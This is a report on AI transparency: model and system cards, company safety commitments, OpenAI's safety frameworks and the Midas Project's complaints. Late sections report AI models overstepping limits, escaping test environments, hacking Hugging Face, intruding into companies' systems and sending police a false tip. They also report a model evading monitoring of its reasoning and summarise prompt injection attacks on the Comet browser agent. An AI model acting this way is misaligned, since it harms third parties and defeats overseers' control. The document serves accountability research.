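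The new item would still apply only to material incidents. It would probably cover events like those at Zillow and Cruise, which those companies disclosed anyway, and perhaps some outages and costly errors that now go unreported. It would not cover the Turkish news outlets' losses unless they became a financial problem for Alphabet. It would also not apply to private companies, which included OpenAI and Anthropic at the time of the proposal. For this reason, Strauss and colleagues also want to reverse 2012 changes to US law that made it easier for large companies to avoid public reporting.

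The SEC has shown little interest in new AI rules. On December 4, 2025, its Investor Advisory Committee voted to recommend that companies define what they mean by AI, describe how their boards oversee it, and report on material uses (Crowell & Moring's *Investor Advisory Committee Recommends SEC Disclosure Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence*, 2025). The SEC's chairman, Paul Atkins, rejected the idea the same day, saying that existing rules already require companies to disclose material information, according to Bloomberg Government's *SEC Chairman Atkins Spurns AI Reporting Push for Companies* (2025). The following month, the SEC asked for comments on how to remove immaterial information from company filings more generally (DLA Piper's *SEC proposes comprehensive reform of Regulation S-K*, 2026).

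*Whose Risks Count?* supports a broader test called double materiality, under which companies would also disclose serious risks to other people, even if those risks wouldn't affect the company's finances. There is some evidence that putting safety information in financial filings can reduce harm, as injuries at US mines fell after operators had to include their safety records. Regulators could also make more harms material under the existing definition by imposing large fines for them. The European Commission, for instance, can fine the largest online platforms up to 6% of their worldwide annual turnover, which any investor would want to know about.

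## What do model cards and system cards leave out?

Model cards are for the people who use a model, but most leave out risks altogether. A few large developers publish long system cards about their safety tests, but they disclose little about training data and seldom give outsiders enough detail to repeat a test.

### Which risks developers name

Hugging Face is a website where companies, researchers and hobbyists share AI models. People who upload a model can add a card, and a standard template prompts them to describe its risks. Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues (2025), in *The AI Model Risk Catalog*, collected all 461,181 cards on the site in July 2024 and looked for that description:

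- 64,116 cards (14%) had a section on risks, limitations, bias or a similar subject.
- 9,668 cards (2%) had real information in that section. In most of the others, the developer had left the template's instructions in place.
- Only 2,672 cards (0.6%) remained after the researchers counted each distinct text once, because developers often copy risk sections from other cards.

The researchers used a language model to extract individual risks from these 2,672 cards, then merged near-duplicates, leaving 2,863 risks.

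Copying from the original model's card can be reasonable, because a developer who adapts a model inherits many of its problems, though a new use may create others. Copying has probably become more common as more people build on existing models. In 2022, 17% of cards had a risk section, and the average section was longer.

Rao and colleagues then compared three sources: the risks developers mentioned, 967 risks that the MIT Risk Repository had gathered from academic and industry frameworks, and 869 incidents from the AI Incident Database. They sorted all three into seven categories. Developers concentrated on two of them. Discrimination and toxic content made up 44% of their mentions and 27% of incidents, and technical failures and limitations made up 37% of mentions and 24% of incidents. They gave the other five less attention than the incident record would suggest:

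| Type of harm | Developers' mentions | Researchers' risks | Recorded incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious use | 4% | 17% | 22% |
| Misinformation | 10% | 6% | 13% |
| Privacy and security | 3% | 12% | 8% |
| Socioeconomic and environmental harm | Under 2% | 18% | 4% |
| Overreliance and loss of human control | 0.6% | 7% | 2% |

The largest shortfall is in coverage of malicious use, which is mostly fraud, scams and targeted manipulation. For example, the developer of one text-to-video model listed the risk that it "outputs realistic faces". A reader might not connect that phrase with fraud, but scammers have used deepfake videos to take thousands of dollars from immigrants to Canada.

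These percentages show which risks developers emphasise, not how completely they disclose them. If a card lists nine kinds of bias and one kind of fraud, fraud makes up 10% of its mentions even though the developer disclosed it. This part of the study also counted copied text each time it appeared, so one widely copied card could shift the totals. Many recorded incidents involve commercial products whose models are not on Hugging Face, and the press may be more likely to report deepfakes than other incidents. A better test would find the card for the model involved in each incident and check whether the developer had named that risk.

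Developers document technical details much more thoroughly than unintended uses or interpretability. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) examined 100 Hugging Face model cards and found that over 90% described the model's architecture, performance measures and computing requirements. About 60% described uses the model was not meant for, and only about 20% covered interpretability, or how well people can explain a model's output.

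### How the Transparency Index scores companies

The Foundation Model Transparency Index covers a small number of major companies in much more depth. Foundation models are general-purpose models that other products can build on. In *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025) scored 13 companies on 100 indicators, using one flagship model from each. A company earns one point for each indicator on which it discloses enough detail:

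- 34 indicators cover how the company built the model, including its training data, computing power and cost.
- 30 cover the model itself, including its abilities, risks, tests and release.
- 36 cover what happens afterwards, including who uses the model and how the company enforces its rules.

Two researchers scored every indicator separately and agreed 89.4% of the time. They settled the 138 disagreements by discussion, then sent each company its results. Companies replied with corrections and new disclosures, which raised the average score by almost 10 points. Earning a point doesn't show that a disclosure is accurate.

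The mean score was 40.69, down about 17 points from 58 in 2024. That comparison is shaky because the researchers changed most of the indicators. Only 9 of the 100 stayed the same, 55 were new, and 36 were modified, split or merged versions of old ones. Several indicators also became stricter. A company could once earn a point by describing its model's abilities in very broad terms, but now it has to list the abilities it specifically trained for.

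The set of companies also changed. Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI entered the Index for the first time, with an average score of 21.5. For the nine companies scored in both years, the average fell from about 55 to 49, based on their individual scores, so the change in companies explains much of the 17-point drop. Among those nine, Meta fell from 60 to 31 and Mistral from 55 to 18, while Writer and IBM improved.

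Some companies stopped disclosing facts they had previously shared. OpenAI named Microsoft Azure as its computing provider in 2024 but named no provider in 2025. AI21 Labs reported one year that it had used 1.2 trillion tokens (pieces of text) for training, but gave no figure the next. No 2026 edition of the Index appears to be out yet.

IBM scored 95, the highest in the Index's three editions. It earned all 34 points for disclosing how it built its model, which it said cost about $10 million. Midjourney and Mistral earned none of those points. IBM's score shows that a company can answer nearly all the Index's questions, but the model is fairly small, and IBM's business customers may demand this kind of information. A company competing to build the most powerful model might lose more by answering.

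### Companies that wrote their own reports

Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) asked 23 companies for a report covering all 100 of its indicators. Seven (30%) agreed, down from 74% in 2024. Companies that declined gave reasons such as being too busy or not considering themselves AI developers. The researchers compiled reports on six other companies from public sources and left out the remaining ten.

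| Who prepared the report | Scores | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| The company | IBM 95, Writer 72, AI21 Labs 66, Google 41, Amazon 39, OpenAI 35, Meta 31 | 54 |
| The researchers | Anthropic 46, DeepSeek 32, Alibaba 26, Mistral 18, Midjourney 14, xAI 14 | 25 |

Companies chose whether to take part, and those willing to write a report may be more open in general. The difference between the two groups therefore doesn't show that outsiders can find only about half of what a company could disclose.

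Wan and colleagues found some evidence that companies that wrote their own reports were more open to begin with. Six indicators depend on something already public, such as a list of changes to the model, so writing a report could not raise a company's score on them much. Companies that wrote their own reports averaged 4.6 points out of six on these indicators, and the others averaged 3.5. This gap was proportionally smaller than the gap in total scores.

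A company that writes its own report can also disclose new information that no outsider could have found, such as an organisation chart. On 59% of the indicators about how a model was built, the only companies that scored had written their own reports. The same was true of 17% of the indicators about the model and 22% of those about its use.

Outsiders also miss public information. The researchers searched for information on the six companies and had an AI agent do the same. The agent found additional information on an average of 13 indicators per company and missed information the researchers had found on an average of 8. The researchers combined the results before scoring, but both searches could have missed the same document.

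Anthropic and Mistral wrote their own reports in 2024 but not in 2025. Anthropic's score fell by 5 points and Mistral's by 37. Anthropic still corresponded extensively with the researchers. Mistral's flagship had changed from a model anyone could download to a closed one. Anthropic also outscored four of the seven companies that did write their own reports, so preparing a report isn't the only thing that affects a company's score.

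### Which tests developers publish

Developers publish results from tests of what a model can do more often than from tests of what could go wrong. In the 2025 Index, 12 of the 13 companies published capability results, but only AI21 Labs, Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI tested for risks before release and published the results at release. Two companies gave outsiders the code and prompts to repeat their capability tests, and only IBM did so for its risk tests. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) likewise found that developers of frontier models rarely report results on standard tests of responsible AI.

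No company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with its test questions. A model trained on the test questions may reproduce memorized answers, so even a truthfully reported score of 90% could be a poor guide to how the model would handle new problems.

Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, compared developers' tests with outside ones. They examined 186 reports that developers published with new models and 248 sources that appeared later, most of them from outsiders. The comparison covered seven subjects: bias, sensitive content, unequal performance across groups, environmental costs, privacy, financial costs, and the working conditions of people who label data or moderate content. The researchers scored the detail on each subject from 0 to 3:

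| Score | What the report contains | Example for bias |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing | No mention |
| 1 | A vague statement | The developer says it checks for bias |
| 2 | A result with little explanation | A score on a named bias test |
| 3 | Enough detail to understand the result | The score, how the developer ran the test and what the result means |

Developers' reports averaged 0.77 for detail, and outside studies averaged 2.64. The method probably exaggerates the difference, because the researchers found outside studies by searching for each subject, and a paper about bias will rarely score zero for bias. A developer's report may cover dozens of subjects but still scores zero for any of the seven scored subjects it skips. The scores measure only detail, so a thorough description of a badly designed test could earn a 3.

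The changes over time are harder to dismiss, because they compare developers' reports with earlier ones of the same kind. The average score for environmental costs fell from 2.25 for models released in the third quarter of 2022 to 0.18 three years later, though the earlier figure covers only four models. Meta reported bias tests in detail for several early models but only vaguely for its latest. Across all developers, reporting on bias also declined, although it recovered somewhat in the third quarter of 2025.

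Only 8% of developers' reports covered content moderators at all, and there was almost no outside research on them either. Outsiders can test a model for bias by asking it questions, but questioning the model won't show them how much the developer paid its moderators.

### When outsiders test the same model

To contradict a system card directly, an outsider needs to run the same test on the same model, which rarely happens. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) gathered about 102,000 published results for 5,816 models and found that only one party had reported a result for 98.2% of model-test combinations.

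Where several organisations had reported comparable results, the scores differed by more than the researchers' 5% threshold in 51.9% of cases. Some of these disagreements are between two outside testers, and small changes in how someone runs a test can change the score, such as giving the model worked examples or letting it write a longer answer. The 51.9% figure therefore doesn't mean that half of developers' claims are wrong.

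Readers usually can't tell which explanation is right, because 96.5% of results lacked at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test. When developers and outsiders both reported on the same model and test, outsiders supplied the settings in 16.6% of cases and developers in none.

*The novelty exposed* (2026) found a related problem in technical reports on open-weight models, which anyone can download. In 22 of 40 reports, the developer had copied some or all of the scores for competing models from other documents. If a new model beats an old one by three points in such a report, the new model may be better, or the test procedure may have been different. Developers reran all the comparison models themselves in eight reports, and eight reports included a third-party evaluation.

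### AI agents

Model cards and system cards can also leave out the risks of agents, because a developer may have tested the underlying model but not the product built on it. For example, an agent with access to the user's email could act on a malicious instruction it reads on a web page, while a chatbot might repeat it.

Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, collected public information on 30 widely used agents as of the end of 2025. They looked for eight kinds of safety information on each agent and found nothing for 135 of the 240 entries (56%). The developers of 25 agents had published no results from their own safety tests, and there was no public information about outside testing for 23 agents. Only ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use had a system card for the agent itself.

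An empty entry means the researchers found no public information, so the company may have run a test and kept the results private. The researchers gave companies four weeks to correct their entries, but only 4 of the 30 offered substantive comments. Developers disclosed information in all eight safety categories for Claude Code, but in only one for the agents from Moonshot AI and Manus.

Outside tests can add to what a developer discloses, as they did for Perplexity's Comet, a browser with a built-in agent. Staufer and colleagues found no published safety evaluation of Comet and no sign of third-party testing, although Perplexity had published research on defending against prompt injection. In these attacks, someone hides instructions in text that an AI system will read. In 2025, security researchers found several prompt injection weaknesses in Comet. One could lead Comet to treat text on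 a malicious web page as a command, and others let attackers use specially written web addresses to extract data from services the user had connected.

Comet had no system card for these findings to contradict, but they gave users information about a risk that the company had not documented with test results. Anyone who judged Comet only by its underlying model's card would have been unlikely to learn about that risk.

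### Missing and late documents

In July 2024, about 40% of the 765,973 model repositories on Hugging Face had no model card. Many of these are probably experiments that hardly anyone uses, so the percentage is weak evidence of how often major products lack cards.

Major developers also sometimes leave out a whole document. According to Wan and colleagues, Meta published a model card for Llama 4 but no technical report. Meta had used the Llama 2 technical report to describe the categories of harmful behaviour it wanted to prevent, and the researchers found no similar disclosure for Llama 4 anywhere.

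A late card is harder to detect than a missing one. If a developer releases a model in March and publishes its card in May, a researcher who checks in December will find a complete set of documents, even though customers had no card to consult when deciding how to use the model during the first two months. To measure lateness, researchers need the dates of both the release and the card, as with Tesla's late crash reports.

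The Transparency Index partly accounts for this by giving credit for risk tests only if the company publishes the results when it releases the model. The nine companies that did not earn that point may have published too late, given too little detail or not run the tests. If a company had promised to publish a risk assessment and did not, it has broken a commitment as well as left the record incomplete.

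### Why developers withhold information

Google gave the Transparency Index some of the most specific reasons for withholding information. It withheld details of its training data partly because of the risk of data poisoning, in which someone plants misleading or harmful material where a developer is likely to collect it. It also argued that precise figures for computing power, combined with other facts about a model, could reveal trade secrets to competitors and help attackers find weaknesses. On environmental impact, it cited the lack of a standard way to measure it.

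For 27 of the 100 indicators, Anthropic gave the same general reason, that the information was proprietary and withholding it protected the company's competitive advantages. Readers can't tell from this whether disclosure would cause serious damage or only mild inconvenience.

The argument about trade secrets is strongest for details that would help a competitor copy a model, and weaker for facts about oversight. For example, Google did not name the outside organisations it had hired to evaluate risks, though doing so would reveal little about how the model works.

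Companies can often describe even sensitive subjects in general terms. Eight of the 13 companies, including Google and Anthropic, disclosed what they do to prevent theft of their models. Wan and colleagues think a company can provide the detail required on this point with little or no loss of security.

Publishing some test details could be dangerous. Rao and colleagues acknowledge that even a list of known failures could help people misuse AI, though theirs contains only risks that developers had already made public. A developer that tests whether its model can help someone make a biological weapon has good reason not to publish the questions and the best answers. The Transparency Index gives a point for repeatable risk tests only if the code and prompts are public, so this developer would lose a point for a sensible decision. It could still publish what danger it tested for, who ran the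 test and whether the result crossed its safety threshold, and let trusted outsiders with inside access audit the rest.

Developers also have self-interested reasons for leaving things out. In ten interviews about social impacts, Reuel and colleagues heard that companies avoid reporting their environmental impact because they don't want to look bad. One interviewee said that their company played down bias because of the political climate. Fear of lawsuits discourages companies from admitting incidents. It also affects what they publish about risk tests and, because of copyright cases, about training data.

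Some gaps have more practical causes. Interviewees described a shortage of staff and of good tests, especially for privacy and the treatment of data workers. One pointed out that a developer renting computers may not know where the data centre is, which makes its carbon emissions hard to estimate. But developers reported environmental impacts more fully in 2022 than in 2025, so a lack of methods can't fully explain the gap. One interviewee said evaluations often go ahead only if they help sell the product, affect business results or are required by regulation.

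## Do AI companies keep the safety commitments they publish?

A developer that leaves a risk test out of a system card breaks a promise only if it had said it would publish that test. Since 2023, the largest AI companies have made many safety promises to the White House, at an international summit in Seoul, and in their own safety frameworks, which are published policies for assessing and limiting severe risks. Researchers who checked the White House promises found public evidence that the companies had done about half of what they agreed to do. For most of the rest, outsiders can't tell whether a company broke its promise or kept it without saying so.

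### The White House commitments

In July 2023, seven companies agreed to eight voluntary commitments on AI safety, security and public trust. Eight more companies signed that September, and Apple signed in July 2024. The commitments carried no penalties, and the White House did not set up a system to monitor compliance.

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, checked all 16 companies. They divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each using the commitments' own words. For each indicator, they searched for documents the company had published by December 31, 2024, and gave a point if these contained enough evidence that the company had done what it promised. They did not use press reports, leaks or outside analysis.

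| Commitment | Indicators | What the researchers found |
|---|---|---|
| Attack models to find their weaknesses (red-teaming) | 3 | Only OpenAI and Anthropic covered every listed type of risk |
| Share safety information | 4 | Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they shared non-public information with the government |
| Protect model weights | 3 | Average score of 17%, with 11 companies on zero |
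| Reward outsiders who report flaws | 2 | Average score of 34%, with eight companies on zero |
| Label AI-generated audio and images | 4 | Average score of 92% |
| Report publicly on abilities, limits and risks | 7 | Every company reported its model's abilities |
| Research risks to society | 4 | Only Google and Inflection showed that they empowered their trust and safety teams |
| Help with society's greatest challenges | 3 | No company earned the point for helping citizens understand AI |

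The reported average score was 54%, though the individual company scores in the paper average 52.5%. OpenAI came first with 83%, or 25 of the 30 points. Anthropic scored 80%, Google 77%, Microsoft 73%, and Amazon and Meta 67% each. These six were also the members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that publishes guidance on safety practices. Apple came last with 13%, but it had signed only five months before the cut-off.

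The companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69%, and those that signed two months later averaged 45%. Both groups had more than 15 months to publish something, so the researchers suspect the commitments suited the first group's businesses better. Some of the later signatories develop few models of their own, but they made the same promise to protect model weights, the learned numbers someone would need to steal to copy a model.

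Two researchers separately scored all 480 company-indicator pairs and agreed on 363 (75.6%). If each had awarded about half the points, as in the final scores, they would have agreed on about 50% by chance, so Cohen's kappa would be only about 0.5. Vague wording in the commitments was a main cause of disagreement. The whole team then settled the disputed scores by discussion.

### When silence counts as failure

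Only the commitment on public reporting required companies to publish anything. A company could keep the other seven commitments in full without telling the public, and Wang and colleagues would still have scored it zero on all seven.

Suppose four companies promise to limit which employees can copy their model weights:

- Company A limits access and describes the limits on its website. It earns the point.
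- Company B has the same limits but keeps them confidential. It scores zero.
- Company C lets any employee copy the weights and publishes nothing. It also scores zero.
- Company D describes limits on its website but doesn't enforce them. It earns the point.

Company B kept its promise but scored lower than Company D, which broke the same promise. The 17% average for protecting model weights therefore measures how much companies disclosed about their security, and their actual security could be better or worse.

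Some companies did describe their security in general terms. Anthropic disclosed a programme for detecting insider threats, and OpenAI and Microsoft disclosed that they used secure research environments with controlled access. Secrecy about security explains only a small part of the low overall average. Even if all 16 companies had met all three indicators on model weights, the average would have risen by about eight percentage points.

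A zero for public reporting is better evidence of a broken promise, because the company had agreed to publish that information. OpenAI missed two of the seven public reporting points, one for its model's limitations and one for its appropriate uses. These zeros still depend on how much detail the researchers thought was enough.

The scoring was also generous in places. Fourteen companies received full marks for labelling AI-generated audio and images, but many of them made no models that produce either. The eight companies that did make such models averaged 84%. The researchers also gave credit for a constructive step even if the company's other conduct worked against it. Meta, for example, earned the point for protecting children because it worked with two child-protection organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

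Some companies published their own accounts of how they had kept the commitments, and the researchers disagreed with parts of those accounts. Meta counted its public documents about its models as information sharing, but the researchers gave credit only for sharing beyond public disclosure. Salesforce cited its bug bounty, which pays outsiders for finding flaws, but did not specify that the bounty covered its AI systems.

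Asking companies directly doesn't necessarily produce more detail. In December 2024 the Brennan Center for Justice, a policy institute at New York University, asked signatories what they had done about each numbered commitment. Amazon (2025) sent a general statement about its AI safety work that described how the company encrypts customers' data but did not mention model weights. Google organized its answer by commitment. On model weights, it named its general security framework and an industry coalition it had helped launch, but did not describe who could access the weights or how it guarded against insiders.

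The scores also can't show whether the commitments changed what companies did. Every company reported its models' abilities, but companies would probably have done that anyway because it helps them attract customers.

### From Seoul to safety frameworks

In May 2024, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul. Nine of them had also signed the White House commitments: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The other seven were G42, Mistral AI, Naver, Samsung Electronics, the Technology Innovation Institute, xAI and Zhipu. Signatories promised to write policies explaining how they would assess risks and at what level of danger they would act.

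Anthropic, Cohere, Google and OpenAI are among the Seoul signatories that have published a safety framework. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) compared the frameworks of 12 companies, so it left out at least four signatories. It used 65 weighted criteria to score how each company identifies, analyses and reduces risks and assigns responsibility for them. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, Cohere scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. Many items were missing or lacked detail.

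The criteria were demanding because the researchers adapted them from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, which have managed serious risks for decades. The study measured what companies had written, and a company might follow a poor framework exactly or ignore a good one, so a score of 18% doesn't mean that a company kept 18% of its promises.

A more detailed framework also makes it easier to catch a company breaking it. Anyone can check whether a company kept a promise to test every new model for four named dangers and publish the results on release day. A company that promises only to take "appropriate" precautions will score worse on content but will be much harder to accuse of breaking its word. This difference has mattered more since January 2026, when California's SB 53 began requiring the largest developers to follow their own frameworks.

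### The Midas Project's complaints about OpenAI

The Midas Project, a non-profit watchdog, has accused OpenAI of breaking that law on several occasions. OpenAI denies it, and no regulator or court appears to have ruled on any of the complaints.

The earliest case concerned GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that OpenAI released in February 2026. It was the first model OpenAI treated as "High" risk for cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework, the policy it uses to classify dangerous abilities. The Midas Project argued that the High rating also required safeguards against the model deceiving people or sabotaging safety research, and that OpenAI did not appear to have put them in place (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*).

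OpenAI replied that its wording was "ambiguous". It said it had meant to require those safeguards only when a model combined high cyber risk with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods. It had explained this in the safety report released with GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI also said that the model had shown no such autonomy, citing indirect tests and its own experts' judgement, but acknowledged that it had no definitive way to measure it.

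Nathan Calvin of Encode, an AI safety advocacy group, thought the original wording was clear. The Midas Project said that even if the wording was unclear, OpenAI should have fixed it before releasing the model. It also doubted that OpenAI could show the model lacked autonomy, since an earlier, less advanced model had topped rankings for completing tasks independently.

OpenAI handled uncertainty about GPT-5.3-Codex's cybersecurity and autonomy abilities differently. The *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* reports no definitive evidence that the model reached the High level for cybersecurity, but OpenAI applied the safeguards because it could not rule this out. For autonomy, it treated the lack of evidence from indirect tests as a reason not to apply safeguards. OpenAI's framework may have allowed both decisions, but an outsider could not have predicted them from its text.

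The dispute resumed in July 2026, after OpenAI models escaped a test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, argued that the models had clearly shown long-range autonomy and asked where the safeguards were. According to *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has...* (Nolan, 2026), several experts also thought the models had reached "Critical", the highest risk level. OpenAI had promised to halt development at that level until it had specified strong enough safeguards.

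The wording was again open to interpretation. One way for a model to qualify as Critical was to find and exploit unknown flaws "of all severity levels" in many well-defended systems. Johnston thought the models qualified on a plain reading, but accepted that the flaws they had used might not be severe enough. OpenAI did not answer Nolan's questions about the rating and said it would publish a technical report after a review.

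#### The missing risk tiers

The complaint of September 2026 was about a newer document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which OpenAI wrote to comply with SB 53 and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI and published on May 28. The framework lists four kinds of severe risk: cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation; and loss of control, in which people can no longer reliably direct a model or shut it down. For most of these, OpenAI defined three tiers of increasing danger.

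OpenAI then released a preview of GPT-5.6 in June, the full model in July and GPT-6 Astra in early September. According to *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026), none of the three system cards had a section for any of the four categories or assigned a tier in any of them. The Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had broken the law at least three times, and its main concern was the missing assessment of loss of control.

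OpenAI told Forlini that it was confident it had complied with SB 53. It had assessed GPT-5.6 and Astra under its older Preparedness Framework instead of the new framework, and had rated Astra Critical for cybersecurity. It said the older policy was still the foundation of its safety work and the new framework explained how its practices fit legal requirements. OpenAI (2026) had given much the same account of how the two documents relate in May, before the complaint.

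Whether OpenAI broke its promise depends on how its wording is read. OpenAI wrote that it would "publish details of these assessments" in system cards or other reporting when a model launches, but it did not expressly promise to publish the tier numbers. It also wrote that it uses tiers to estimate risk "where appropriate and practicable", which leaves it free to decide when to use them. But OpenAI also wrote that it reviews the tiers for each category before it accepts a risk, so readers could reasonably expect the published details to include the result of that review.

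The strength of the complaint also varies by category:

- For cyberattacks, a reader can largely work out the missing tier, because the definition of tier 3 closely resembles that of Critical in the Preparedness Framework.
- For harmful manipulation, OpenAI had called its approach "exploratory" and defined no separate tiers, so it had no number to publish. It could still have published details of how it assessed the risk.
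- For loss of control, OpenAI had defined three tiers, though it described most of them as exploratory too. The Midas Project says that the Preparedness Framework includes no assessment of this risk, so the other rating can't fill the gap.

In the Astra system card, OpenAI disclosed that Astra could evade monitoring of its written reasoning in adversarial tests, mostly ones in which researchers had told it to try. It also reported that Astra was less likely overall than GPT-5.6 Sol to violate security and safety restrictions. The ability to evade this kind of monitoring is part of OpenAI's definition of tier 2 for loss of control. But OpenAI did not publish a tier for Astra, so readers could not tell whether it had put the model in tier 2, put it in another tier or made no such assessment.

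The complaint makes a stronger case that OpenAI failed to publish an understandable assessment of loss of control than that it assessed nothing, because the company could have assigned tiers internally.

#### What California has done

When Nolan asked about the February complaint, the California Attorney General's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation, so the lack of a public finding is not evidence that the state examined the complaints and cleared OpenAI.

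California did open a formal investigation into the Hugging Face incident. The California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) announced a subpoena to OpenAI and said the department was also monitoring the AI industry's compliance with state law. In November the department sued OpenAI. The department's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that the company misled the public about how carefully it tested its models and failed to follow its own internal policies.

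The state and The Midas Project both accuse OpenAI of not doing what it said it would. The state's lawsuit, brought under California's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, is about how OpenAI contained and monitored models during testing. The Midas Project's September complaint is about what OpenAI left out of its system cards, so a ruling against OpenAI in the lawsuit would not necessarily settle whether it had to publish the risk tiers.

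### Promises that are hard to check

Small differences in wording make some promises in OpenAI's new framework easy to check and others almost impossible for outsiders to prove broken.

| OpenAI's promise | Can outsiders check it? |
|---|---|
| Publish a log of material changes within 30 days | Mostly, but OpenAI decides which changes are material |
| Publish details of risk assessments when a model launches | Partly, because the system card is public but "details" could mean many things |
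| Decide every six months whether to update the reports on its most capable models | Not if it decides against an update and publishes nothing |
| Seek advice from outside experts, which it says it "may" do | No, because it could ask nobody and still keep its word |

Vague wording caused a similar problem with the White House commitments. Companies promised to reward outsiders for finding flaws but did not specify which flaws. A year after the first companies signed, Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House* quoted the independent researcher Zach Stein-Perlman, who thought a bug bounty could exclude many problems with AI models and still arguably comply. Google, Microsoft and Meta had bug bounties that technically met the commitment but excluded jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's safety rules.

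Companies sometimes have good reasons to be vague, because testing methods change quickly and a rule that names a particular test may soon be out of date. A company could keep the freedom to change tests by promising to publish which ones it used and why. Wang and colleagues recommend that every commitment state its goal and what evidence would show that the company had met it.

When a company revises its safety framework, a researcher checking compliance has to know which version applied when the company acted. Suppose a framework requires outside testing before every release. The company removes that requirement on June 1, releases a model without outside testing on June 10 and explains the change on June 30. A researcher who checks the release against a copy of the framework from May will wrongly accuse the company of breaking it, while one who reads only the new version will find full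 compliance and may never learn that the company dropped the safeguard nine days before the release.

A permanent public record of each version would help with both mistakes. Anthropic has an update page that lists the changes between versions of its safety policy, according to *From Risk Framework to Public Claim*. OpenAI has promised a log that should serve the same purpose, but the company can take up to 30 days to publish an entry, and a model may already be in wide use by then.

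A log of changes to a safety framework may omit new interpretations of it. OpenAI explained in the documents released with GPT-5.3-Codex why it read its Preparedness Framework as exempting the model from certain safeguards, so it did not need to rewrite the framework. To check that release, an outsider had to compare the framework with the explanation and decide whether OpenAI had clarified an existing rule or changed it.

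OpenAI's commitments are also harder to check because it uses two frameworks. The Preparedness Framework rates models as High or Critical, while the newer document uses numbered tiers, and OpenAI acknowledges that the two may define catastrophic risk differently. A table matching the ratings to the tiers would let readers check a model against both.

Companies can make their commitments easier to check by listing them in one place. Wang and colleagues praise a page on which Anthropic lists its voluntary commitments and links each one to what it has done. They note that the page gives outsiders specific claims to test, though it doesn't prove that Anthropic has kept its commitments. They also suggest that companies publish a report on each commitment six months after making it, saying whether it led them to do anything they wouldn't otherwise have done.

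## How did the frontier AI incidents of 2026 come to light?

In 2026, models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google acted on other organisations' computer systems during training or testing. Some of the developers took months to find out, and couldn't have disclosed the incidents before then.

The table gives four dates for each case, all in 2026, and the party that noticed it first. A dash means that entry is unclear.

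| Case | Happened | Developer detected it | Told affected parties or officials | Public learned | Found first by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI models attack Hugging Face | July 8–13 | July 19–20 | July 20 | July 16 (the attack), July 21 (OpenAI's role) | Hugging Face |
| OpenAI agents use a German wiki | May and June | Reportedly weeks before September 4 | European Commission, by September 7 | September 4 | The wiki's moderator |
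| Three intrusions by Anthropic models | From April | July 24 | July 27 | July 30 | Anthropic |
| Fourth intrusion by an Anthropic model | January | August | By September 9 | September 9 | Anthropic |
| Models act on the internet in UK government tests | By July 28 | – | – | August 4 | The UK testers |
| Meta model enters another company's systems | – | – | – | August | – |
| Google models enter companies' systems | – | – | – | September | – |
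| Anthropic model files visa applications | May and August | – | By October | October | Anthropic |
| Anthropic model sends police a false tip | July | Late September | Early October | October | Anthropic |

Where the dates are clear, most of the delay usually came before detection. Anthropic took up to three months to find the intrusions it announced in July, but published within a week of finding them. Anthropic took about two months to notice the false police tip, and told the police soon afterwards. A deadline that starts when the company learns of an incident would have done little to shorten these delays. The German wiki is the main exception, because OpenAI reportedly knew about it for weeks and said nothing in public.

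### Hugging Face

Hugging Face, the model-sharing website, discovered the July attack before OpenAI knew about it. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on July 16, was the earliest public account and described an intrusion by a swarm of AI agents. The company had already contained the attack and reported it to law enforcement, but did not know which model the agents were using. The Decoder reports that Hugging Face contacted the FBI before OpenAI realised that its models were responsible.

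Hugging Face used AI to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events and reconstruct the attack. Its staff first tried commercial models, but the models' safeguards blocked the requests because they contained real attack data. The staff then switched to an open-weight model on their own computers. A smaller victim without that option might have learned much less about the attack.

OpenAI published its account in a technical report on August 26. On July 17, it contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. Two days later, a monitoring tool flagged unusual activity on OpenAI's own systems. While investigating, staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored. They contacted Hugging Face on July 20 and learned that it had already replaced two of those credentials and had found the name of an OpenAI server in its own investigation.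 Hugging Face might therefore have traced the attack to OpenAI without OpenAI's help.

OpenAI had also missed earlier warnings:

- In late May, an internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board and noticed that agents had reached the internet without permission.
- On June 27, a security alert led staff to a test in which agents were using the message board. The staff on call decided that the test could continue.
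- On July 4, heavy use by the agents knocked out an internal service. Staff found that someone had taken control of it, shut it down and added restrictions. Cybersecurity tests resumed on July 7, and agents reached the internet the next day.

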